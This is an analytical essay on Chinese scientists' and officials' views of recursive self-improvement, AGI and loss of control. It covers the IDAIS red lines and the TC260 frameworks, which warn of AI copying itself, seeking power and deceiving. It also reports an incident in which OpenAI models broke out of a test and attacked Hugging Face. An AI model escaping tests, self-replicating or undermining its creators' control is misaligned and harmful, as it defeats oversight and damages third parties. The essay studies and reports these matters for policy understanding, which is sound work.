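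Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), has at some point answered all five of the questions that make up the belief. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces his views to a 2015 article, in which he argued that nothing fundamental prevents a machine from surpassing the brain, because engineers could approximate the brain in hardware or in simulation. He presented RSI as only one of several advantages such a machine would have, along with faster parts and the ability to work without rest and in any number of copies. His forecasts for AGI have stayed close to 2045.

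Huang is less settled about the danger and what to do about it. In 2015 he hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that it was too early to know whether humanity would meet angels or devils. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking for a six-month pause. In a mid-2025 interview he said that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and that the answer is a stronger shield. He also claimed that the letter was why GPT-5 had not yet appeared. Logogram finds this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. Huang's institute has produced little safety research, which is a reason to doubt how far he acts on his warnings.

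### Control as an engineering problem

Zhang Bo, who helped found the field of AI in China in the 1970s, thinks people have already lost control of AI. In a 2022 speech he said scientists used to expect this only when robots approached human intelligence, but it had happened while the machines were still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are opaque and unreliable, and can fail in ways their designers can't predict. Like some other Chinese experts who talk of losing control, he was referring to something much more ordinary than a machine takeover.

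Yet Zhang also worries about more capable machines. Logogram quotes his view that machines can't become intelligent and also obey completely, because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. If he is right, AI gets harder to control as it improves, whether people or machines improve it, and RSI would only make the problem arrive sooner. Zhang has warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Logogram suggests he means long-term goals, strategic planning and awareness of its own situation, which would make his worry much closer to the Western one than the word "consciousness" suggests. He proposes testing and supervising AI throughout its development and restricting machines that surpass people. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

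Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes an "AI-45° Law", which holds that AI's safety should advance at the same pace as its capabilities. On a graph of one against the other, progress would follow a 45-degree line. Taken strictly, the rule would require a laboratory to hold back a model whenever safety research fell behind, but Zhou mostly uses it to argue for more safety research.

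His proposed "Causal Ladder" sorts safety techniques into three layers. The lowest uses basic training to produce a model that behaves roughly as intended. The middle layer lets people intervene in the system, and the highest lets the system reflect on its own values and the consequences of its actions. Logogram objects that some items on the ladder, such as a way for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves, are research goals rather than working techniques. This seems right, and it means that Zhou has no finished plan for a superhuman system. But his laboratory runs one of China's largest and best groups of safety researchers, so the evidence that he acts on his concern is stronger than it is for Huang.

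Xue Lan is a governance scholar at Tsinghua whose own arguments are mostly about institutions. In April 2026 he joined Zeng on a panel hosted by the US senator Bernie Sanders, and said that existing AI agreements were fragmented and less effective than they should be. MIRI counts him among those concerned about the "deadly potential of superhuman AI", but quotes only this remark about agreements. The best evidence that he fears superhuman AI is a joint statement warning of existential risk that he signed in March 2024, though his signature doesn't show why he accepted the warning.

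### Doubts about large language models

Scientists can fear superintelligence and still think that language models will never produce it. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected statements by senior scientists at China's top AI institutes and found them highly sceptical that language models alone could lead to AGI.

Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is the most critical of scaling. He says that making existing models larger cannot produce AGI, because they lack a cognitive architecture and can't reason about causes. He likens China's achievements in language models to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. His own approach centers on Tong Tong, an agent in a simulated world. In an interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he says the agent started in a small room with toys,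 moved into an apartment with a family, and now solves problems in a town. He calls it the first AGI agent, and says that most people in companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise money.

Zhu is promoting a rival programme, and an agent that does simulated housework falls well short of AGI. He clearly believes AGI is possible, but his argument is about how to build it, so it gives little evidence of whether he thinks AGI is dangerous or wants anyone to slow down.

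Other critics want to add to language models rather than abandon them. Ya-Qin Zhang says that the models waste computing power and don't truly understand the physical world, and he wants to combine them with explicit knowledge, such as physical laws. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Z.ai, thinks that making models larger will keep helping for a long time but may not be enough for AGI. Huang wants systems that process live information from several senses as well as stored data. Two scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Xu Bo and Pu Muming, propose replacing the standard method of training neural networks with rules closer to how synapses change in a brain. Zeng's view is closer to Zhu's. He believes that only an AI that mirrors the brain and its evolution can be truly meaningful and beneficial to people, and his team is building a system of artificial neurons that communicate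 in timed pulses.

Hannas and colleagues note that these criticisms are not peculiar to China, and Western critics of language models have made most of them too. For the academic literature, Hannas and colleagues gathered 78 papers through keyword searches, discarded 15 as off topic and picked out 24 as examples of research on the models' shortcomings. That is enough to show a serious body of work, but they were looking for criticism, so it is unclear how many Chinese researchers share these doubts. Several of the critics also run laboratories that would benefit if language models turned out to be a dead end. The study appeared in January 2025, so its quotations are about older models than the ones in use now.

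Whether these doubts count against RSI depends on which weakness the critic has in mind. If language models can't reason about causes, as Zhu says, then they probably can't do original research, and a loop in which they design their successors would stall early. If they only lack an understanding of the physical world, the loop could still run, because most AI research happens on computers. An AI that was bad at physical tasks might be good enough at programming and experiments to discover the brain-like design that Zeng wants. Someone can therefore believe that AGI needs a body and still expect software to do much of the inventing.

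Chinese scientists more often describe a loop that runs through robots in the physical world than one that runs inside a data centre. The physical loop should improve AI more gradually, because trials take time and robots are expensive. Qian calls it "far slower to close". It counts as RSI only if the system also improves how it learns or designs its successor, so a robot that only gets better at folding clothes doesn't qualify. Some Tsinghua researchers come closer to RSI by proposing robots that would revise their own goals, memory and underlying model.

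Qian also suggests that China's shortage of advanced chips makes this theory attractive, because it gives less weight to computing power and more to manufacturing, where China is strong. She thinks that sincere belief in the theory and its convenience have developed together. If so, some Chinese scientists may take software-driven RSI more seriously once they have more chips.

### The joint statements

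International statements allow a more direct comparison because Chinese and Western scientists sign the same text. The most important series comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang founded in 2023 with two of the West's best-known AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

| Statement | What the signatories wanted | Signatories from China include |
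|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 | Zeng, Huang |
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Zeng |
| IDAIS-Oxford, October 2023 | Red lines, and a third of AI research budgets for safety | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng |
| IDAIS-Beijing, March 2024 | Specific red lines, including one on self-improvement | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, Huang, Xue |
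| IDAIS-Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, safety assurance, research on verification | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, Xue, Tang |
| IDAIS-Shanghai, July 2025 | Safeguards against AI that deceives its makers | Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A conditional prohibition on superintelligence | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang |
| IDAIS-London, 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang |

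IDAIS's 2024 Beijing statement, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, bears most directly on RSI. Its first red line rules out AI that can replicate or upgrade itself unless people have explicitly agreed and taken part. The signatories applied this to an AI that creates new systems at least as capable as itself, which is very nearly a description of RSI. They wanted developers to show that their models would not cross the line, and governments to register the largest training runs.

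A company could let AI design its next model without crossing the red line if engineers approved each step, and the signatories did not specify how much human assistance is enough. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, signed the statement, and two years later his company's co-founder told staff that the company would work on self-improving AI. That plan doesn't necessarily cross the red line, so Zhang's signature is weak evidence that he would avoid RSI, though it does suggest he accepted that unsupervised self-improvement is dangerous.

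The signatories were also vague about timing. They warned of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes", wording that both someone who expects AGI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2045 could sign.

The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, built on the Beijing one. Its signatories asked developers to prove to their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines. In Shanghai in 2025, the participants turned from future systems to existing ones, declaring that some already show both the ability and the inclination to undermine their creators' control. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao, Zhou, Xue and Fu Ying among those who attended, and Yao's and Zhou's institutes helped host the event.

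The London statement of 2026 is mostly about people misusing AI. Its signatories warned that groups with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and they named loss of control as one of the broader challenges. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang both signed it.

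Yao and Zhang went furthest in October 2025, when they signed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names both. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Two of China's most senior AI scientists therefore agree with the most worried people in the West that governments should slow AI down. The institute's newsletter also lists a "Peng Zhang" among the AI company executives who signed. He may be the head of Z.ai, but the newsletter does not give his company.

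Chinese names are much harder to find on *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter that deals most specifically with RSI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to pace "automated AI development". More than 1,100 of the 1,134 people who signed by the first day worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The leading signatories whom Fortune (2026) names, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, work for Western companies. Someone in China may still have signed, since 267 entries in akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), are anonymous.

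The letter had few or no Chinese signatories, but that is weak evidence of what Chinese researchers believe. It was meant for employees of frontier AI companies and addressed to Washington, and an engineer at a Chinese company would take a considerable risk by petitioning the American government. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Jack Clark, who all work in North America, wrote the September 2026 paper on the intelligence explosion with others, and it is unclear whether any of their co-authors work in China.

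### How common the worry is

The 2024 study by Wasil and Durgin is the best-known attempt to compare what American and Chinese experts say about extreme risks from AI. For China, they first searched for 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence", or AGI) and used the results to choose further search terms, such as 生存风险 ("existential risk") and 对齐 ("alignment"). They gave priority to officials and to scholars at institutions that advise the government. For the United States, they used a similar method, focusing on policymakers and on testimony to official bodies. They concluded that experts in both countries worry about AGI, intelligence explosions and AI that escapes human control.

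Wasil and Durgin were almost certain to reach this answer, because they looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. They say they did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. A professor in either country who thought superintelligence impossible would not have appeared in the study. The study also has little evidence on intelligence explosions, which are mentioned in one of the seven Chinese quotations on safety and none of the five American ones. The one that mentions them comes from a paper by Peking University computer scientists, who wrote that the default result would "inevitably be catastrophic".

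Wasil and Durgin describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an "influential minority". This seems sensible, and it fits the seniority of the people who sign the statements. But it is a judgement, because Wasil and Durgin did not count the scholars who disagreed.

### Do they say what foreigners want to hear?

Sceptics object that foreigners keep meeting the same few senior people, who tell them what they hope to hear. In 2025 the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a congressional hearing that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about AI risk in China.

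The signatures partly support the first half of the objection. Going by the affiliations in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, 17 people based in China signed at least one of the first three IDAIS statements. Nine signed only one, and four signed all three: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue and Zhou also sit on the steering committee of Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), and Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng are among the contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Yao is listed under the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute in the Singapore document but under Tsinghua in NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI*, so counting institutions instead of people would exaggerate how many people are involved.

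Chinese scholars other than the regular signatories have also discussed the subject outside these meetings. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote a long essay on superintelligence, which Ding translated in *The Bostrom of China*. *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025) compares scientific proposals for averting disaster. A recent AI conference in Beijing had sessions on RSI, according to *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*, though such sessions may attract people who want to build it as well as people who fear it.

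The second half of the objection is weaker. Most of the statements by Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo that Logogram collected are in Chinese, and many come from speeches given to entirely Chinese audiences and never promoted abroad. Huang was writing about recursive self-improvement eight years before the first IDAIS meeting, when he had little to gain from Western approval. But Logogram thinks it plausible that some experts talk about safety partly to join a global class of farsighted scientists, especially those who came to the subject recently and say little of substance. Statements in Chinese aren't guaranteed to be candid either, because the Party monitors what scientists say.

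Caution in front of foreigners can also lead Chinese researchers to say less than they think. The visitors in *Mandate of AI* asked Chinese AI researchers about the future and repeatedly got the same modest answer, that they wanted AI to replace them. The visitors took this as a safe thing to say to Westerners who might write it down. If that is typical, foreigners may hear too little about Chinese researchers' ambitions and fears.

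Some signatories also have access to the government. The Carnegie Endowment points out that Xue advises the State Council and that Fu Ying was a vice foreign minister. After the Beijing meeting in 2024, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to the organisers. This proves little, because the group included several Turing Award winners and officials are usually polite to such guests. But if the Chinese scientists had only wanted to please foreigners, they would have had no reason to take the same message to their own government.

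The signatories do not speak for their universities either. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue all work at Tsinghua, whose security studies centre, CISS, published an article that treats "existential risks" as an American framing of AI risk. According to the article, the phrase draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems and makes American technology companies look like essential partners in controlling them.

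## What Chinese official texts say

Chinese regulators have warned since 2024 that AI might escape human control, and in September 2026 they described recursive self-improvement as a trend to watch. China's leaders are less specific. Xi Jinping has said that AI must always remain under human control, without explaining how people might lose that control. The leadership's plans deal mostly with catching up with the United States and spreading AI through the economy, and analysts disagree about whether AGI is a main aim.

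### How much weight a text carries

Xi's speeches matter most, because officials and writers below him have to repeat and apply them. Zhang Hongshi (2026), head of a state research academy in Guangxi, does this in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a *People's Daily* article on making AI development safe and controllable. He quotes Xi on AI risk, calls the remarks the "fundamental guide" (根本遵循) to the subject, and spends the rest of the article on proposals for audits, standards and liability. Xi's wording is general enough to support many proposals, so it is poor evidence of which risks he has in mind.

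A Politburo readout, the summary that state media publish after a meeting, is also authoritative and usually brief. It sets out what officials should emphasise, and they have to work out how. State Council plans are more practical, since they set tasks and deadlines for ministries. Specialists draft TC260's non-binding frameworks, so these contain more technical detail and are better evidence of what China's experts believe. A minister's essay mainly shows his ministry's priorities, and may also be an argument for giving it more power.

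Articles in Party journals are the hardest to weigh because their authority depends on the byline. *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal, prints Xi's speeches alongside pieces by officials, scholars and staff. In July 2026 it ran *让技术永远成为人的工具*, on keeping technology a human tool, under the name Wen Ping, which is a commentary pen name according to Sinocism's translation. A pen name in a Party journal often stands for an editorial team, which gives the piece more weight than an outside scholar's but far less than Xi's. Other pieces appear on the journal's website under the website's name. *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister magazine, introduced three scholars' essays on AI in June 2026 as material "for readers' reference", which let the editors publish the arguments without endorsing them.

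All of these texts are public, but the Party also issues internal instructions that outsiders rarely see. The most useful evidence in the public texts is a change of wording between successive texts of the same kind. The State Council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) in 2017, and Xi used the same three adjectives in July 2026, so those words are not evidence that recent advances have changed the leadership's mind.

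For each main text, the table gives the wording closest to RSI or loss of control. Only Framework 3.0 names RSI unambiguously.

| Date | Text | Kind of text | Closest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council plan | "safe, reliable and controllable" |
| April 2023 | Politburo readout | Leadership summary | guarding against risks, none of them named |
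| May 2023 | Beijing's measures on general AI | City policy | "new paths" towards general AI |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Regulator's framework | AI copying itself and seeking control |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Diplomatic proposal | risk assessment and emergency response |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Regulator's framework | a sudden leap, then a contest for control |
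| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | National plan | AGI, named apart from large models |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech to the World AI Conference | Leader's speech | "always under human control" |
| September 2026 | Chen Yixin's essay | Minister's essay | adversaries who exploit AI |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Regulator's framework | RSI (自我递归提升) |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* article | Party journal | 智能爆发 and a threat to human survival |

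### General AI in the early plans

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the fullest argument that Beijing has wanted AGI from the start. It begins with the State Council's 2017 plan and relies on two phrases, one of which calls for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力). But in machine learning, generalisation only means that a system performs well on data it has not seen before, which engineers also want from a face-recognition program.

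The other phrase, 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, does contain the Chinese term for AGI. The Jamestown Foundation translates it as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". However, 通用 ("general") could describe the mathematical models instead of the intelligence, in which case the State Council was asking for mathematics that works across many kinds of AI. The Jamestown Foundation is inconsistent on this point, because it quotes the phrase but later says that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" 通用人工智能 by name. The plan is therefore weak evidence that the State Council expected human-level AI, and no evidence that it believed in RSI.

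At his first Politburo study session on AI, in October 2018, Xi urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI and make disruptive breakthroughs, and he called AI a strategic lever in global technological competition. The Jamestown Foundation concedes that he did not use the term AGI but argues that his plan presupposed it. The speech does not support that conclusion, since a leader could want all of this for better factories, weapons and surveillance.

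The Politburo did use the term in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the readout of its meeting, it told officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, create an environment for innovation, and guard against risks. As the dispute over translation showed, it may have meant human-level AI or only general-purpose models like ChatGPT. It didn't name the risks, and officials at the time could as easily have thought of false information and politically unacceptable answers as of machines escaping control.

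A month later the city of Beijing published measures for promoting 通用人工智能 that use the term in both senses. City officials wanted to explore "new paths" to it through robots and brain-inspired systems, which treats it as a future technology. They also wanted to apply it to government, medicine, finance and self-driving cars. The practical steps included pooling computing power from several cloud providers and building open training datasets. Much of this would be useful for chatbots even if nobody ever builds AGI.

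Other local governments mostly used the term for technology that already existed. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia attracted more than 120 companies to a competition for applications of 通用人工智能, and Anhui's competition attracted over 300 teams. The organisers must have meant large models already on the market, because entrants couldn't have built applications of a technology that didn't exist. The competitions are better evidence of how quickly provincial officials adopt a phrase once the Politburo has used it than of the state's pursuit of AGI, though the Jamestown Foundation describes them as part of that pursuit.

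The research programmes are stronger evidence, because officials in Beijing and Shanghai have paid for research into AGI in the strong sense. Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, three years before the Politburo's readout. Its head, Zhu Songchun, thinks chatbots are a dead end and has no interest in relabelling them as AGI. In April 2025 Shanghai announced an AGI programme with five branches: embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. Neither programme was built around software that designs its own successor, although Shanghai's "scientific intelligence" might include it.

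### How the regulators' warnings changed

The idea that people might lose control of AI appeared in China's diplomatic texts before it appeared in the country's safety frameworks. In October 2023 the government published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for ensuring that AI always remains under human control. This was a principle for developers to follow, and the Initiative did not describe what would happen if they failed.

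TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, warned that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. Most of this list is familiar to Western AI safety researchers, who have long argued that a system with almost any goal would benefit from more resources and from surviving, and might therefore resist people who tried to correct it. That argument doesn't require self-awareness, and its inclusion suggests that the framework also draws on an older idea of a machine that becomes conscious. The framework puts these risks at the end of its section on ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order.

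A year later, the second framework also warned of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" that would enable AI to do these things, according to Mint. Regulators who expect a sudden leap can't rely on noticing the danger as it grows, and they would have less time to react than if the change were gradual. The framework still didn't explain what would cause such a leap.

The word 跃迁 ("leap") does not by itself indicate a belief in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence, because Chinese planners also use it for the economy. Yang Jianlei (2026), in the *Red Flag Manuscripts* collection *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, quotes the 15th Five-Year Plan, in which planners promise a "revolutionary leap" (革命性跃迁) in productive forces. The State Council used nearly the same phrase in AI Plus.

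TC260's third framework, published on 14 September 2026, names RSI and presents it as a trend that has already begun, whereas earlier editions put the danger in the future. According to Mint, the framework also notes that AI increasingly acts on people's behalf, works in the physical world and deceives. The first edition listed frightening outcomes, the second described a sudden trigger, and the third describes a mechanism. This is the best evidence in any official text that some Chinese specialists take RSI seriously.

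But the drafters do not forecast an intelligence explosion, and someone could share their concern about the pace of AI while expecting progress to level off. It is also unclear how many people's views the wording reflects. Committees compile such documents from many contributions, and a sentence may get into a preface because one contributor wants it and nobody strongly objects.

The texts that Beijing writes mainly for foreign governments were slower to change. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 covers infrastructure, open-source software, standards and help for developing countries. Its passage on safety calls for risk assessment, sharing information about threats and emergency response, but doesn't mention self-improving AI. Beijing wanted support from governments with little AI of their own, most of which had more reason to worry about access to the technology than about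 AI escaping human control.

### Xi's two sentences

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference with his clearest statement on the subject. In a sentence that Zhang quotes in full in Chinese, he asked his audience to take seriously the "endogenous and derived risks" of AI, build laws and systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent misuse, and ensure that AI is always under human control. He had asked the Politburo for nearly the same systems in April 2025, and ended with the usual phrase "safe, reliable and controllable". His 2026 demand for human control was stronger than that phrase, though it repeated the Global AI Governance Initiative almost word for word.

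Xi's next remark limits how much can be read into this. According to Mint, he immediately added that countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and should not put one country's security above that of others. Mint reads this as criticism of the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, and no other reading seems likely. Xi wanted AI under control, but he did not accept that its dangers justify denying China the chips needed to build it.

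Those two sentences are consistent with different beliefs about superintelligence. A leader who considers AI an ordinary industrial technology would resent losing access to chips, though less than one who expects AI to decide which country dominates the century. Some Western supporters of chip controls argue that having fewer developers at the frontier would make a dangerous race easier to stop, but in these sentences Xi clearly rejects that argument when China is one of the developers.

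In the same speech Xi compared AI to a thousand-li horse (千里马), a legendary horse said to cover about 500 kilometres in a day, and said that it must run both fast and steadily. Within three weeks, Party writers had interpreted "steadily" in quite different ways. Two days after the speech, a commentator for Qiushi's website (2026) published *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳*, which says that "stability without speed is stagnation" and that speed without stability is recklessness. The article lists biased algorithms, information bubbles, misuse of data and a wider gap between rich and poor countries as risks, but does not mention AI acting against people's wishes.

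Then OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 24 July the same website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong Yan (2026) explains the attack using Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips ends up using the whole planet for them. Such a system has no malice but removes whatever is in its way. Zhong concludes that a developer can check that everything an AI writes is harmless and still fail to make it safe, because hundreds of small, innocent steps can add up to something its designers never imagined.

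This passage, on the website of the Party's theory journal, is a good summary of a central argument in Western AI safety. Zhong also reports Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that people lose control of AI completely, and the objection by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people with such fears are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concludes that a growing number of people regard loss of control as real and no longer as science fiction. But he never mentions AI that improves itself. In his account, the danger is a capable system with a badly chosen goal, and the remedy is sensible goals, limited permissions and clear boundaries.

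Zhong also criticises other governments. He writes that Europe regulates so strictly that it holds back innovation, while America leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety, and he cites the attack as proof. He rejects the idea that people should refuse to develop or use AI. A reader in the Party could conclude that loss of control is a real danger and mostly an American problem.

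Meng Fanzhe (2026) took up the same incident on 6 August in a *People's Daily* commentary, *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*. Meng argues that it shows governance has fallen behind technology, and that rules should provide certainty where the technology is uncertain. He also presents the response to the attack as a point in China's favour. Hugging Face's engineers could not use several closed models to analyse the attack because the models' safety restrictions blocked the work, so they used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that they could run on their own machines. Meng concludes that open models help make AI safer because more people can look for flaws.

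This works for ordinary software flaws, and it worked for Hugging Face. It works much less well if the danger is a model that can improve itself, because nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it. Meng doesn't consider that problem, which suggests he wasn't thinking about RSI when he praised openness. He also had an obvious patriotic reason to praise it.

### Chen Yixin's list of threats

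Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released Framework 3.0. Mint reports that he called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground in the rivalry with the United States. He warned that AI could threaten Communist Party rule, critical infrastructure, data security and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploit it.

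Chen's concern with a rival's AI fits his job, since his ministry catches spies and would have little to do with a laboratory accident. It is harder to reconcile with Xi's complaint about overstretching national security, unless Xi meant only other countries.

Chen's essay and Framework 3.0 show that speaking of "Beijing's view" can be misleading. Within about a day, the security minister described AI as a weapon that rivals might use, and a technical committee described it as something that improves itself and may develop in ways people can't foresee. The two views can support opposite policies, because a government that shares Chen's fear will want more powerful AI quickly to defend itself. The committee's concern is a reason to go more carefully, but the committee has much less power than Chen.

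### The *Qiushi* article on human survival

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published an unusually stark warning about AI. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, the journal said that in an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

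In *Qiushi*'s warning, 智能爆发 probably means a rapid rise in what AI can do. The term can also mean a boom in the AI industry, but that reading is unlikely because the warning also describes machines acquiring their own goals, which a boom wouldn't cause. The passage clearly shows concern about loss of control and extinction. It is ambiguous evidence of a belief in recursive self-improvement, because the term doesn't specify whether AI would cause the rise by improving itself.

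Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has studied Chinese AI policy for years, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The qualification about the outlet matters, because the *People's Daily* had printed something at least as strong ten months earlier, on 9 January 2026. This was the conversation in which Zeng Yi argued for slowing down on superintelligence. He told the commentator Peng Fei that undue haste could lead human society into a danger from which it could never recover (Peng and Zeng, 2026).

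Peng's part in that conversation has received less attention than Zeng's. As the newspaper's own commentator, Peng treated loss of control as a serious possibility whose effects would cross borders, and complained that some developed countries were pressing the accelerator to the floor. Zeng replied that one country might create the first superintelligence but could not make it safe for everyone without others, and he asked for an international body with the power to act. The editors could present all this as the opinion of a distinguished scientist. The new development in November was a similar warning in the Party's theory journal.

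jacquesthibs notes that some may read the passage as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, and that *Qiushi* did not call for anyone to slow down. There is something to be said for treating it as a signal all the same. Party officials study the journal to learn which ideas are acceptable, and after November an official who wanted to raise the risk of extinction could quote it. The timing, just before a summit at which AI was on the agenda, also makes it unlikely that nobody senior had thought about how the passage would look.

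But the journal and its sister publications print incompatible ideas about what AI is. In June, Yang wrote in *Red Flag Manuscripts* that AI is not a mysterious "digital life" and that people do not want to develop another mind independent of their own. He attributed the fear of machines replacing humans to a misunderstanding of the technology, which he warned could lead to strategic misjudgement. He sees AI as a tool of production in the Marxist sense, with no consciousness or values of its own. The November article alone was no more a directive to act on the risk of extinction than Yang's was a directive to ignore it.

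Later articles are a better test, because when the leadership adopts a new line, other Party media usually repeat its wording within weeks. Zhang's article appeared in the *People's Daily* on 1 December, and *Qiushi*'s website carried it. Zhang lists systems getting out of control, along with malicious misuse, as a source of risk to public safety. But he doesn't mention an intelligence explosion or human survival, and he relies on Xi's July speech for authority. His proposals include audit trails, a human backstop for high-risk systems and a list of forbidden practices. These are sensible measures for AI that people sell and use, but they would do little about a system redesigning itself inside a laboratory.

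The Global Times, another state newspaper, was even more dismissive of the idea of a Chinese scare about AI. After the *New York Times* ran an opinion article predicting one, the Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* compared the prediction to a work of fiction. It argued that Americans were the ones panicking, while public discussion in China was "notably more clear-eyed". The Global Times is a combative tabloid and would probably have mocked the American article in any case, but its editors evidently did not believe that the Party now wanted the public to be alarmed.

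The two articles suggest that *Qiushi* made it easier for Party members to discuss extinction but did not tell them to do anything about it. This is a small sample from only two weeks, and a change in policy could take months to show.

### Does Beijing want AGI, or wider use of AI?

The Jamestown Foundation argues that the Party is both spreading AI through the economy, which earns money and political support now, and pursuing frontier research, which may lead to an AGI that China controls. It says these two aims support each other, and that describing Chinese AI policy as pragmatic covers only the first. It sees a steady progression from the 2017 plan, through local experiments, to the national plans of 2025, by which time it says AGI "had crossed a threshold" and become part of the core of industrial strategy.

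Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, makes the case for the opposite reading in her introduction to an essay by the Chinese political economist Di Dongsheng. She calls the pursuit of superintelligence the dominant American approach, describes it as "messianic" and risky, and thinks China's leaders have so far favoured adopting AI for particular uses. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares the American pursuit to a quest for divine enlightenment and contrasts it with a Chinese path of specialised systems that bring tangible returns. He wants Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomacy to persuade other countries to adopt Chinese AI. Di is recommending this path as well as describing it, so his account may make Chinese policy seem more consistent than it is.

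AI Plus is the main text in dispute. The Jamestown Foundation says it contains targets linked to AGI, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. But the State Council's numerical targets are for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents, which is meant to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A country could meet both targets with today's models. None of the passages the Jamestown Foundation quotes from AI Plus contains the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能. The foundation links agents and large models to AGI by calling them "AGI-adjacent".

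The Jamestown Foundation similarly concludes that AGI had entered national industrial strategy from a June 2025 meeting of the industry ministry, which told officials to coordinate "general large models" (通用大模型) with models for particular industries. But a general large model is something like ChatGPT or DeepSeek, and the 15th Five-Year Plan later mentioned such models and AGI separately. This distinction weakens the Foundation's reading of the 2025 texts but supports its broader case, because it shows that by March 2026 AGI had its own place in China's most important planning document.

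Translation affects the argument about Xi too. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to 占领先机、赢得优势 in AI, which the Jamestown Foundation first translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The Chinese has no word for "decisive". 先机 means an early opening, such as a chess player or a company gets by moving first. The English makes Xi sound as if he believed that whoever leads in AI will prevail over all rivals, but the Chinese supports only the weaker claim that moving early is an advantage.

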